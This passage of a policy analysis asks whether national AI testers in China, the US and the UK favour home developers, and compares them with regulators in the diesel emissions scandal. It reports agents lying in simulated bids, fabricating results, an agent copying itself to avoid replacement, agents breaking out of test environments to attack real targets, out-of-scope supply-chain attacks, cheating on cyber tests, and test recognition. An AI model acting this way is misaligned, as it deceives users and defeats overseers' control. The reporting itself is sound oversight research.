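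The results in the other three columns are also mostly unfavorable to Chinese models. ByteDance's Doubao was the best at manipulating votes and GPT-5.2 the worst. Claude was the only model with no unsafe responses in the memory test, while GLM-4.7 had the most. That test had only 40 cases per model, so the differences among the models with unsafe rates between 62.5 and 80 percent could easily be chance, but Claude's zero is too far from the rest to be chance. The warning about downloaded code was tested on far more cases and showed the clearest difference between the countries. It reduced the rate at which Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 used the malicious code to 21 percent or less, but every Chinese model and Grok 4 still used it in at least 60 percent of cases.

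Some of the American models' advantage may come from the filters that American companies run on their own servers, since a Chinese laboratory could hardly have obtained versions without them. Filters can't be the whole explanation, because Doubao and Qwen3-max are closed models too. The scoring is also hard to blame, because the laboratory had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro decide what counted as unsafe in the memory and code tests.

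The laboratory still had discretion over which models to include and what to emphasise. Its description of the selection mentions DeepSeek, but the list of 13 models includes none from DeepSeek and none of the laboratory's own. Leaving the country's most famous developer out of the main comparison is odd, whatever the reason. DeepSeek V3.2 does appear in a smaller test of agents built on four Chinese models, where it did moderately well. Before any changes to the agents' instructions, 23 percent of 30 attacks with hidden instructions succeeded against it, compared with 3 percent against MiniMax-M2.1 and 53 percent against one of Alibaba's models.

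Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as their example of how badly models went wrong in the memory test. Its average was the second lowest of the 11 models tested, though it had the largest rise in sales, from 40 to 100 percent. They do not comment on Claude's clean record. Elsewhere they criticise Qwen3-max, Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS by name, so their emphasis is only slightly unfavourable to American models.

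Liu and colleagues also make plain mistakes. They write that no model got past a firewall, but their own table lists one success each for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. They name Seed-OSS as the lowest scorer in the cyber test, though Kimi K2 and Grok 4 scored lower. Without the doubtful firewall points, Claude would score about 0.27 and GPT-5.2 0.21, both still ahead of Qwen3-max.

An outside ranking also has Chinese and American developers in a mixed order. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores developers on the risks covered by the European Union's code of practice, with higher scores for safer models. Anthropic gets 73.5 and OpenAI 67.5. Z.ai, at 59.3, is level with xAI and well ahead of Google, while DeepSeek's 31.6 is close to Meta's 33.9. In both sets of results, the developer seems to matter more than the country, and Anthropic does well. This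 agreement is some reason to trust the Shanghai figures, although the tests differ.

### Chinese findings of deception in Chinese models

Like the Shanghai report, *ForesightSafety Bench* comes from state researchers, in this case at the Beijing institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It reports one of the worse results for a DeepSeek model, with jailbreaks that often worked against one variant of DeepSeek V3.2.

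In October 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which AI agents, many running on Chinese models, behaved deceptively, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them. The Straits Times published the story as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. In one study, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had agents bid for simulated customer contracts. Each agent knew what its product could do and what the customer wanted. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and on Moonshot's Kimi K2 made at least one false claim in 88 percent of sessions, and those running on DeepSeek V3.2-Exp did so in 84 percent. The agents deceived more when they could learn from earlier rounds.

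Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested 11 agents with broken tools and missing files. Agents running on both Chinese and American models guessed, substituted other sources or fabricated results instead of admitting failure. At Fudan University in Shanghai, an agent running on an Alibaba model copied itself to another computing environment, without being told to, after finding information that it was about to be replaced.

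These publications count against the idea that China's government simply protects its leading companies. Researchers at state universities and a state-backed laboratory named Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and nobody seems to have stopped them. The papers are weaker evidence than a bad report from a regulator would be, because academics gain from striking results and can easily download Chinese models, so choosing to test them takes no political courage. American models in the bidding experiment gave similar results, so it did not make the Chinese companies look worse than their American rivals. Reuters notes that the media reported only a few cases more widely, including one in which an Alibaba-linked agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. A government can let researchers publish freely in technical papers and still keep a finding from most customers.

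Lingua Sinica points out that DeepSeek's own technical paper showed a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. In September 2026 the company also disclosed that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards.

These results are harder to interpret if a model can tell when it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, measured this ability with a test first developed by Anthropic. Over a few months, models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) went from almost never recognising the test to recognising it nearly as often as American models. Claude 4.5 Opus recognised it almost 80 percent of the time. The finding shows that Chinese models have this problem, but not that Chinese officials are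 willing to report it, because Neo Research is not backed by the Chinese state.

### Official statements about American AI

On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, deputy director of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, warned about models that had escaped their test environments, saying the incidents showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". She spoke of major technology companies without saying whether they were American or Chinese. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models, so most listeners would have thought of American companies. Her words were strong, but they described events that the companies themselves had admitted. Lutnick's statement on DeepSeek went further, naming a foreign product and telling people not to rely on it.

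The governance framework that the CAC's experts issued two weeks later takes the same general approach. It warns that models may acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators or hide what they can do, and it treats these as risks in any model.

A bigger report shows that Chinese institutions find it easier to discuss risks than to say which models pose them. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) in November. One of the report's two leaders works at the Beijing institute and the other at Cambridge. Contributors include CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as British and French organisations. The passage on risk refers to "frontier models" without naming any, and cites tests by UK AISI and METR, an American non-profit. The report also assesses how ready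 24 countries are to govern AI, with a caution against treating the result as a ranking. With so many companies contributing, it was unlikely to call one of their products dangerous, but it doesn't call American models dangerous either.

In private, CAC officials have been less protective of Chinese models than one might expect. According to an unnamed foreign diplomat, they said in July that Kimi K3 was about three to six months behind the leading American models. That roughly matches the lags that American and British testers have measured for other Chinese models. Officials trying to promote a national champion would have claimed that it had caught up. But a modest estimate may also help China diplomatically, because Washington restricts chip exports partly out of fear of Chinese progress.

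Other official commentary is more openly competitive. After some American executives called for a slowdown in the most advanced AI development, Chinese researchers and state media replied that slowing down could preserve the American lead. These replies are about American strategy rather than the safety of any American model, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese testers would score one.

### Safety results for 31 of 857 models

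Most public evidence about a model's safety comes from its developer, and Chinese developers publish little. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a safety result tied to a specific model for 31 (3.6 percent), and for nine models (about 1 percent) the result was available by the day of release. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The figures Reuters reported do not account for the other 13.

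According to Arab48, an Arabic news site, SemiAnalysis counted 741 product models and 116 research models, and looked for test results in model cards, release notes and technical reports. It did not count general statements that a company had tested its model, and it did not apply a result for a company's main model to the model's other sizes and versions. A developer that releases one model in ten sizes and publishes thorough tests of only the largest would therefore score 10 percent. SemiAnalysis warned against turning the companies' shares into a safety ranking, because companies name and count their versions differently.

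SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major models and would probably score higher than 3.6 percent, but measuring the difference would require applying the same rules to all their releases, including small and outdated models. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model along with public tests of dangerous capabilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding does not depend on how one counts versions.

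SemiAnalysis looked only at the developers' own documents, so Shanghai AI Laboratory's scores for GLM-4.7 or Kimi K2 would not have raised the figure. The state-backed laboratory had made public information about these models that their developers may not have disclosed.

### Why so little is public

The research record doesn't look as though the government holds back bad results about Chinese models and releases bad results about American ones, as one would expect if it were protecting its firms. The best evidence for protection is CAICT's certificates, which companies seek voluntarily, and perhaps DeepSeek's absence from the Shanghai laboratory's main comparison. Carnegie's Scott Singer told Reuters that nobody knows whether China has had an incident like the Hugging Face attack, because it might not have become public. Protection is therefore still possible, but a secret incident is hard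 to use as evidence.

China's rules better explain why results on dangerous capabilities are missing. Developers have to satisfy the regulator, the CAC, about content but have no duty to test for dangerous capabilities, so many may have no such results to publish. Firms would focus on what the CAC checks whether or not the government wanted to help them. The rules do not explain why the results of the content tests stay private. A regulator might withhold those because a list of questions that a chatbot answered wrongly would amount to a list of forbidden statements.

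Some testing happens in private. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all say they regularly test their systems, and Arab48 cites a DeepSeek document describing safety evaluations and simulated attacks. The CAC's estimate of Kimi K3's lag suggests that officials also have unpublished assessments, though they could have taken the figure from public benchmarks. Outsiders cannot tell how strict this testing is, just as they cannot with CAISI's unpublished work.

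Guidance that China issued in May 2026 may help to separate these explanations. It says that agents in sensitive areas or key industries could face extra testing and product recalls. If developers have to run such tests, rules about content will no longer explain a lack of results. If Beijing then publishes failures by foreign-built agents but withholds those by Chinese ones, the evidence that it is protecting Chinese agents will be much stronger than it is now.

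## The UK AI Security Institute, which mostly tests foreign models

Britain is a useful comparison with the United States and China because its tester has few domestic firms to protect. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and no other leading developer is based in Britain. UK AISI therefore spends most of its time on American and Chinese models. It depends on American companies, and lately on the American government, for access to the models it most wants to test.

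### Powers, money and scope

UK AISI cannot force companies to hand over models or act on its findings, and ministers have so far not changed that. In July 2025 a written question in Parliament asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Clark (2025) answered for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised stronger protections against AI threats. An analyst at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

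Transformer put the British institute's funding in July 2026 at almost six times CAISI's, which implies a budget of somewhat under $90 million a year, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, counted over a hundred technical experts at the institute. The institute is also better connected than CAISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director appointed in 2025 came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

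Parliament has found the institute harder to reach. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July 2026 to meet its staff, and complained on 7 September that nobody had confirmed the request until that week.

The institute's new name in February 2025 came with a narrower description of its work. In a letter to another committee, the technology secretary explained that "Security" better reflected the focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). The narrower scope keeps the institute away from some politically awkward judgements. None of the posts UK AISI had listed by late October 2026 is about party propaganda in Chinese models, so it has not had to decide, as CAISI did, which statements about China count as false.

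### Findings on American models

On 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a team had been comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents had gone beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions the institute counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. The institute found no evidence of real harm.

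Mythos 5 had 43 of the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, and the other five models had 44 between them, none of them bad. If one of the ten bad runs was GPT-5.6 Sol's, the other nine were Mythos 5's, or 21 percent of its runs compared with 3 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the nine runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. The 21 percent is therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this again.

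The institute's own mistakes contributed. As usual in its cyber tests, it had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, but it had not told the agents what they were allowed to do online. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to think that the task could not be solved within the rules. Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the set-up, though OpenAI pointed out in its own account that the prompt had named several systems as out of scope.

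UK AISI has an interest in presenting the incident as a discovery about the models rather than a security lapse by a government laboratory. The report does describe the behaviour as exactly what the institute exists to uncover, but it also lists the mistakes and announces an outside review by METR, the American non-profit.

The institute then ran a planned experiment, which it published on 28 September. It tested three OpenAI models in a simulation isolated from live systems and counted how often each one completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other programs rely on) against targets outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked permission first, which the older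 models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other targets.

The cyber filters were off again, and OpenAI designed its ordinary safeguards to block such behaviour. The institute's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation. That could bias the rate in either direction, because a model might behave better when it suspects a test or worse when it thinks nobody can get hurt. All three rates also come from OpenAI's models, so they don't show whether those models behave worse than Anthropic's or Google's.

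On 21 July UK AISI reported that every model it tested had sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to finish the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the rate at 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that the rates are minimums, because the automated monitor may have missed cases. The institute has also ranked rival companies' products by name. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of its expert-level cyber tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6, GPT-5.4 52.4 and Opus 4.7 48.6, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

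In December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute disclosed that a set-up error had given the models more access at the start than the researchers intended, which probably made the task easier.

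Those results were politically convenient. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that the prime minister already had them when he announced, the day before publication, that it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. A tester close to a government that wants to act on AI risk has a reason to produce alarming results, whichever country the models come from. But the official comment was more restrained than Lutnick's on DeepSeek. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI could now reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

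No American government body appears to have published anything comparable about an American model. The nearest equivalents are the 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which CAISI's predecessor wrote jointly with the UK institute. Since then, CAISI has scored American models mainly to compare Chinese models with them. American developers have disclosed break-ins by their own agents, but a company's account of its own failure is a different kind of evidence from a state tester's report.

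### Access that Washington can interrupt

UK AISI gets access to closed models before release because their developers agree to it. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Three months later, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* cites a Politico report of 24 September for this. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head at the time, Sean Cairncross, was also among the officials who reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. A senior official said the government wanted to make American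 systems secure before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, saying that only American organisations had it.

The institute regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Accounts differ on how much access it lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes an American block on all foreign testers, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers had never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1. In the same article, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

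The institute therefore has a reason to go easy on American models that is unrelated to protecting British firms. If it embarrassed an American company at a bad moment, the company or the White House could cut off its access to models. Its published reports show little sign of such caution. The report on GPT-6 Astra came out four days after Politico's story, before access was restored. It found that the model, working as an agent, attacked targets it had been told to leave alone, which is likely to put off the developer's customers.

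The institute could still be lenient in what it leaves out. Public descriptions of its agreements with developers mention early access but not who decides what it may publish, or when. It tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release but published the Zero Energy results about two weeks after, so the first customers had to rely on what OpenAI chose to disclose. Its results on safeguards can also be less specific than its results on cyber ability. In December 2025, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's release on a survey of two years of testing, reported that testers could get past the safeguards of every system and that the strength of safeguards varied across companies. Its headline findings did not name the companies, which a buyer would have wanted to know.

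British hopes for American investment are another plausible pressure, though reports on the September dispute do not connect it with any investment deal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York that week, pitching Britain to Trump and business leaders. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* quotes him describing the aim as a "sweet spot" between encouraging AI and keeping it safe. The Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade jointly published Narayan's October speech, so the ministry that handles AI policy also seeks investment, much as CAISI's parent department also promotes American industry.

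Britain may also gain AI companies of its own to protect. The government told the Lords in June that it was putting £500 million directly into British AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British firms that test AI systems, for example by helping to set the requirements for government contracts that only domestic testers could win. They acknowledge that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit. The change would also give the institute an interest in the success of British companies, which it now largely lacks.

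### The missing reports on Google's models

If UK AISI favoured a home developer, it would most likely be Google DeepMind. The table counts posts on the institute's website, up to 26 October 2026, whose title or summary shows they are about particular developers' models.

| Developer | Posts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5; Mythos Preview; Mythos 5 |
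| OpenAI | 3 | o1; GPT-5.5; GPT-6 Astra |
| Chinese developers | 2 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro; Kimi K3 |
| Google | 0 | |
| Meta, Microsoft and xAI | 0 | |

The institute has published less about Google than about Anthropic or OpenAI. Its one post about Google DeepMind, from December 2025, announces a new agreement to do research together. The institute also has personal ties to DeepMind, and reported in early 2024 that it had recruited leaders from there.

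Home bias is not the only explanation. Meta and xAI, which are not British, have no posts either. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to MPs in September that it tests models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". Four of the nine posts are about cyber ability, in which Google's models probably did not lead. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's cyber test, Gemini 3 Pro came well behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

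That reasoning is less convincing for safeguards and misbehaviour, where the weaker developers deserve more attention. Google came well behind Anthropic and OpenAI in the ranking based on the European Union's code of practice, so tests of its models would probably have produced findings worth publishing. UK AISI may have tested Gemini models and passed the results to Google privately, or included them in studies that did not name every model.

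Google's newest model offers a better test of these explanations. Narayan announced in October that the institute was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, so no one can still say that Google's models are not important enough to test. If the institute publishes a report as detailed as the one on GPT-6 Astra, the gap will look like a matter of priorities. If it publishes nothing on Argon while continuing to report on Anthropic and OpenAI, home bias will be harder to dismiss.

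### Testing with allies

Working with other countries might keep a national tester impartial. The main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

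The network's 2025 exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, and Kenya's institute wrote some of the tasks. UK AISI presented the exercise as a way to improve methods for testing agents. The network's 2026 meetings, including one in Seoul in July, covered best practice and open questions in evaluation.

Once a member of the network has agreed to a common way of running and scoring agents, it will find it harder to use a different one when a model from its own country does badly. Members without a leading developer, such as Kenya, have less reason to favour anyone's models. But the network's exercises were meant to improve testing rather than to judge particular companies, and no member has to follow its advice. Rost's report that the United States had withdrawn from its joint testing commitments suggests that the network has the least influence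 over the government with the most firms to protect.

The network also can do little about a bias that its members share. Its founding members are mostly American allies, and it includes no Chinese institute that could object to a test or propose one.

An alliance between governments may affect what their testers publish. When UK AISI writes alone, it names the American models that behaved badly. Its joint report on Kimi K3 with CAISI, its American counterpart, named the Chinese models but presented the leading American ones only as an unnamed group. The developers may have asked for this, or the models may not have been public, and one report is weak evidence.

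Two institutes are a better check on each other when they test separately than when they sign the same report. UK AISI and CAISI ran separate cyber tests of GLM-5.2, and their results agreed. But separate tests may still share errors if they use the same tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, the British institute's testing software. If Inspect handled open-weight models badly, for instance, every tester that relied on it could understate those models' capabilities in the same way.

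## Diesel cars: national approval authorities and manufacturers at home

Once one member state of the European Union has approved a new car model, the others ordinarily have to let it onto their roads. This is mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's test or approval without repeating it. AI testers, by contrast, can decide whether to rely on each other's results.

### How type approval works

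The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) describes the procedure, called type approval. The manufacturer submits a prototype to one country's approval authority. A technical service, which is a testing body accredited by that authority, then checks the prototype against more than 70 requirements, either in its own laboratory or in the manufacturer's. If the car passes, the authority issues a certificate valid throughout the EU.

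A European Parliament committee of inquiry found that manufacturers could choose their technical service and that most testing took place in the manufacturers' own laboratories. Manufacturers could also test a new model many times before inviting the technical service to the final run. The authorities and technical services made only the checks that the law required, and fees were a significant part of their revenue.

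An approval authority may be lenient both to protect a local manufacturer and to keep a paying customer. If it is strict, the manufacturer can get its next model approved in another country, and the car will still end up on the strict country's roads. The pollution is spread over every country where the car is sold, but only the authority that approved it collects the fees.

A tester that depends on fees from the carmakers it tests can be biased even in a country with no large carmaker of its own. Luxembourg has none, yet the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened legal proceedings against it for imposing no penalty on Volkswagen, as it did against Germany, Spain and Britain. AI institutes in smaller countries could be biased in the same way if they depend on developers for computing credits.

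### How Volkswagen's software came to light

The official emissions test was easy to recognise because, for decades, cars went through the same 20-minute driving cycle on rollers in a laboratory, at set temperatures. Volkswagen put software known as a defeat device in its diesel cars, which detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on only while it lasted. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide (NOx), a harmful exhaust gas, as the American standard allowed, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). AI testers face a similar problem with models that recognise a test, although a model can learn to do so without anyone programming it to.

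European officials knew by 2004 or 2005 at the latest that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017). They generally blamed an unrealistic test and manufacturers who tuned their cars to pass it. Hardly anyone suspected illegal software, although American authorities had found defeat devices in light vehicles in 1995 and in heavy ones in 1998.

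The discovery began in 2014, when outside researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, measured what Volkswagen's diesels emitted in use. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that they found high NOx emissions in older and newer models, which had different exhaust-cleaning systems. This led the EPA and California's air regulator to investigate. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* records that the EPA sent Volkswagen a notice of violation on 18 September 2015, covering four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015. Volkswagen then admitted that the software was in 11 million vehicles worldwide. About 8.5 million of them were in Europe, according to *Type Approval Authorities'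 EMIS hearings* (2016), a briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

### What the German authority had not checked

In June 2016 the German government answered questions from Green members of parliament about the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport office that serves as Germany's approval authority. The answers, published as the Bundestag's *Offene Fragen nach dem Bericht der Untersuchungskommission „Volkswagen“* (2016), show that the KBA had never looked for defeat devices before the scandal. The government gave three reasons.

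It argued that the KBA could not vary the approval test, because mutual recognition requires every country to test to the same agreed standard. The argument has some merit, since other countries will accept a result only if they know how the authority obtained it. But a manufacturer can program a car to recognise a test that everyone knows in advance. A regulator can address both problems by running the standard test for the certificate and a surprise test to check the result.

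The government also said that before September 2015 nobody had reason to design a test for defeat devices. That is hard to accept, given the American cases and the known gap between laboratory and road emissions. A 2013 report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre had already discussed the possible use of defeat devices.

The last reason was that the KBA had no legal basis for investigating cars already on the road. It would have needed that legal basis to order a recall, but not to measure exhaust, as the West Virginia researchers had shown.

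The Green members also asked about the EPA, which had learned of the software by questioning Volkswagen's emission readings until the company confessed, not by inspecting its code. The government replied that the American legal system was different and that German authorities must establish the facts themselves. It could not say how many diesel models technical services had tested on manufacturers' premises, and said that finding out would take unreasonable effort.

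All this was negligent, but it is weak evidence that the KBA favoured a German company. According to the Parliament's inquiry, no authority in the EU searched for defeat devices before September 2015, and none ran any approval test other than the standard one. Dutch or Italian officials would therefore have missed Volkswagen's software too.

The KBA moved quickly once the Americans had acted. It ran its first tests on 21 September 2015, three days after the EPA's notice, according to a file in the Bundestag's records. On 24 September the government told it to look at other manufacturers as well, according to the Bundestag's *Fragen zum Bericht der Untersuchungskommission „Volkswagen“*. By late October the KBA had ordered Volkswagen to recall its cars, as ministry papers published by the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2021) show. The European Parliament's official summary of its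 inquiry, *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*, therefore wrongly describes all the recalls as voluntary.

Germany penalised Volkswagen, but not through the KBA. The company paid €1 billion to Lower Saxony, one of its main shareholders, and its subsidiary Audi paid €800 million to Bavaria. Both payments were for unfair economic gains and poor supervision. As of February 2019, no member state had fined any manufacturer for breaking the type-approval rules.

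The repairs were also modest. Most recalled cars received only new software. Austrian, German and Swiss motoring clubs tested nine of them on a motorway cycle and found that NOx had fallen by 25 percent on average, to about 590 milligrams per kilometre. The limit for that generation of cars in the official test was 180 milligrams. In the United States, Volkswagen had to either retrofit its cars to cut emissions or scrap them.

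### Germany accuses Fiat

German officials also tested foreign cars after the scandal. In May 2016 the German press reported that the KBA also suspected Fiat Chrysler, the Italian-American carmaker, of cheating. One Fiat model's emission controls had shut down after 22 minutes, two minutes after the standard test would have ended. IndustryWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Suspected of Emissions Cheating, Too* (2016) reports that the KBA sent its findings to Italy and the Commission, and that the German government complained of Fiat's "uncooperative attitude".

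Italy had approved the car, so the decision was Italy's. Autocar's *Fiat suspected of using emissions cheat devices* (2016) reports that Italian authorities ran their own tests and found that the Fiat 500 met the legal requirements. EUobserver identifies the disputed model as the Fiat 500X and reports that Germany asked the European Commission to mediate.

Both countries' measurements may have been correct, because a car whose emission controls run for 22 minutes will pass a 20-minute test. If Italy relied on the standard cycle, its finding was consistent with Germany's but did not show whether the controls shut down after the test. The legality of a shutdown depended on the reason for it, because EU law banned defeat devices but let manufacturers reduce emission controls where necessary to protect the engine.

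On 17 May 2017 the Commission opened a case against Italy. It was concerned that Fiat Chrysler had not shown that the device was technically necessary, and asked Italy whether it had failed to order corrective measures and impose penalties, as ANSA's *EC opens FCA infringement procedure (3)* (2017) reports. Italy had asked for a postponement at the last minute, according to DW's *Brussels acts on Italy's failure to probe Fiat* (2017). The European Commission's *Car emissions* quotes the responsible commissioner, Elżbieta Bieńkowska, as concluding that enforcement "can no longer be left solely to individual Member States".

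Four and a half years later, in December 2021, the Commission was still calling on Italy to enforce penalties in the case, Euronews (2021) reported.

Either government in the dispute may have been biased, since each had a reason to reach the conclusion it did. Italy cleared an Italian brand. Germany accused a foreign competitor while its own largest manufacturer was in disgrace, and the German government would have welcomed a finding that others had cheated too.

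The evidence reflects worse on Italy. The Commission, which had no car company to defend, asked mostly about what Italy had failed to do. The Parliament's inquiry also describes manufacturers whose emission controls became less effective at about the time the test would have ended, and treats this as a sign of a possible defeat device. It does not name Fiat in that passage, but the description closely matches the KBA's finding.

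The evidence that Germany was easier on its own firms is mixed. In the June 2016 answers, the government declined to judge an Audi A6 whose emissions approval came from another member state. It left the decision to that state's authority and mentioned that Audi had promised a voluntary improvement. The KBA had been less reserved about Fiat, whose approval was also foreign. But the government gave the same answer about a Chevrolet approved abroad, and in 2015 the KBA had asked other European authorities to act on cars from Audi, Skoda and Seat, all Volkswagen brands. So Audi may have been treated differently from Fiat more because it was willing to cooperate than because it was German.

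The German file that mentions the KBA's first tests is more suspicious. American authorities had objected to a system that affected how an engine warmed up, and German officials concluded that the problem was specific to American law. In Europe, they wrote, the system needed no separate certification, so having it was not a violation, and they did not object to it as long as the cars met the limits. They added that the investigation was not yet complete. Their reading may have been legally sound, but it relied heavily on official limits that had just proved easy to cheat.

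The Commission took action against both countries, and had already opened a case against Germany for failing to penalize Volkswagen when it opened the one against Italy. The Local's *EU launches legal case against Italy over Fiat emissions* (2017) reports that the Commission had challenged seven countries, including Germany and Britain, the previous December.

### Whether American regulators were harder on foreign firms

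Some Germans wondered why it took an American agency to catch a German company. Diesel cars would have been a good target for a regulator that wanted to hurt foreign competitors, since few American manufacturers sold them. But American manufacturers sold many diesel engines for trucks, and the EPA had pursued those manufacturers long before.

| Year | Manufacturer | Vehicles | Agreed to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
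| 1998 | Seven truck-engine makers, five of them American | 1.3 million engines, emitting up to 3 times the NOx level | $83.4 million civil penalty; more than $1 billion in all |
| 2016–17 | Volkswagen group, Germany | Cars emitting up to 40 times the NOx standard | $1.45 billion civil and $2.8 billion criminal penalties, plus $4.9 billion for clean-air projects and electric-car charging |
| 2024 | Cummins, United States | More than 600,000 trucks recalled | $1.675 billion settlement |

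In 1998, the US Department of Justice named the seven companies: Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Navistar, and the truck divisions of Renault and Volvo. According to the EPA, their engines passed its test and then turned off emission controls on the motorway. Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reports that the companies denied breaking the law and claimed the agency had known about their designs.

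The 1998 case shows that American officials would act against American companies for much the same offence, but not that they punished American and foreign companies equally. Volkswagen's penalties were about 50 times as large in total as the 1998 civil penalty, which came to about $64 per engine. Volkswagen's conduct explains part of the difference, because its cars exceeded the standard by far more and the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy and obstruction of justice.

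Fines had also risen generally by the time of the Cummins settlement. Cummins, an American company and one of the seven from 1998, agreed to pay 20 times the penalties all seven had paid then, though only about two-fifths of Volkswagen's. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins to Spend $2 billion in ‘Defeat Device’ Settlement* (2024) reports that the EPA found the Cummins devices through wider testing it began after the Volkswagen scandal. Three cases with such different conduct can't settle whether foreign firms pay higher penalties for being foreign, but they show that the EPA didn't pursue only foreign firms.

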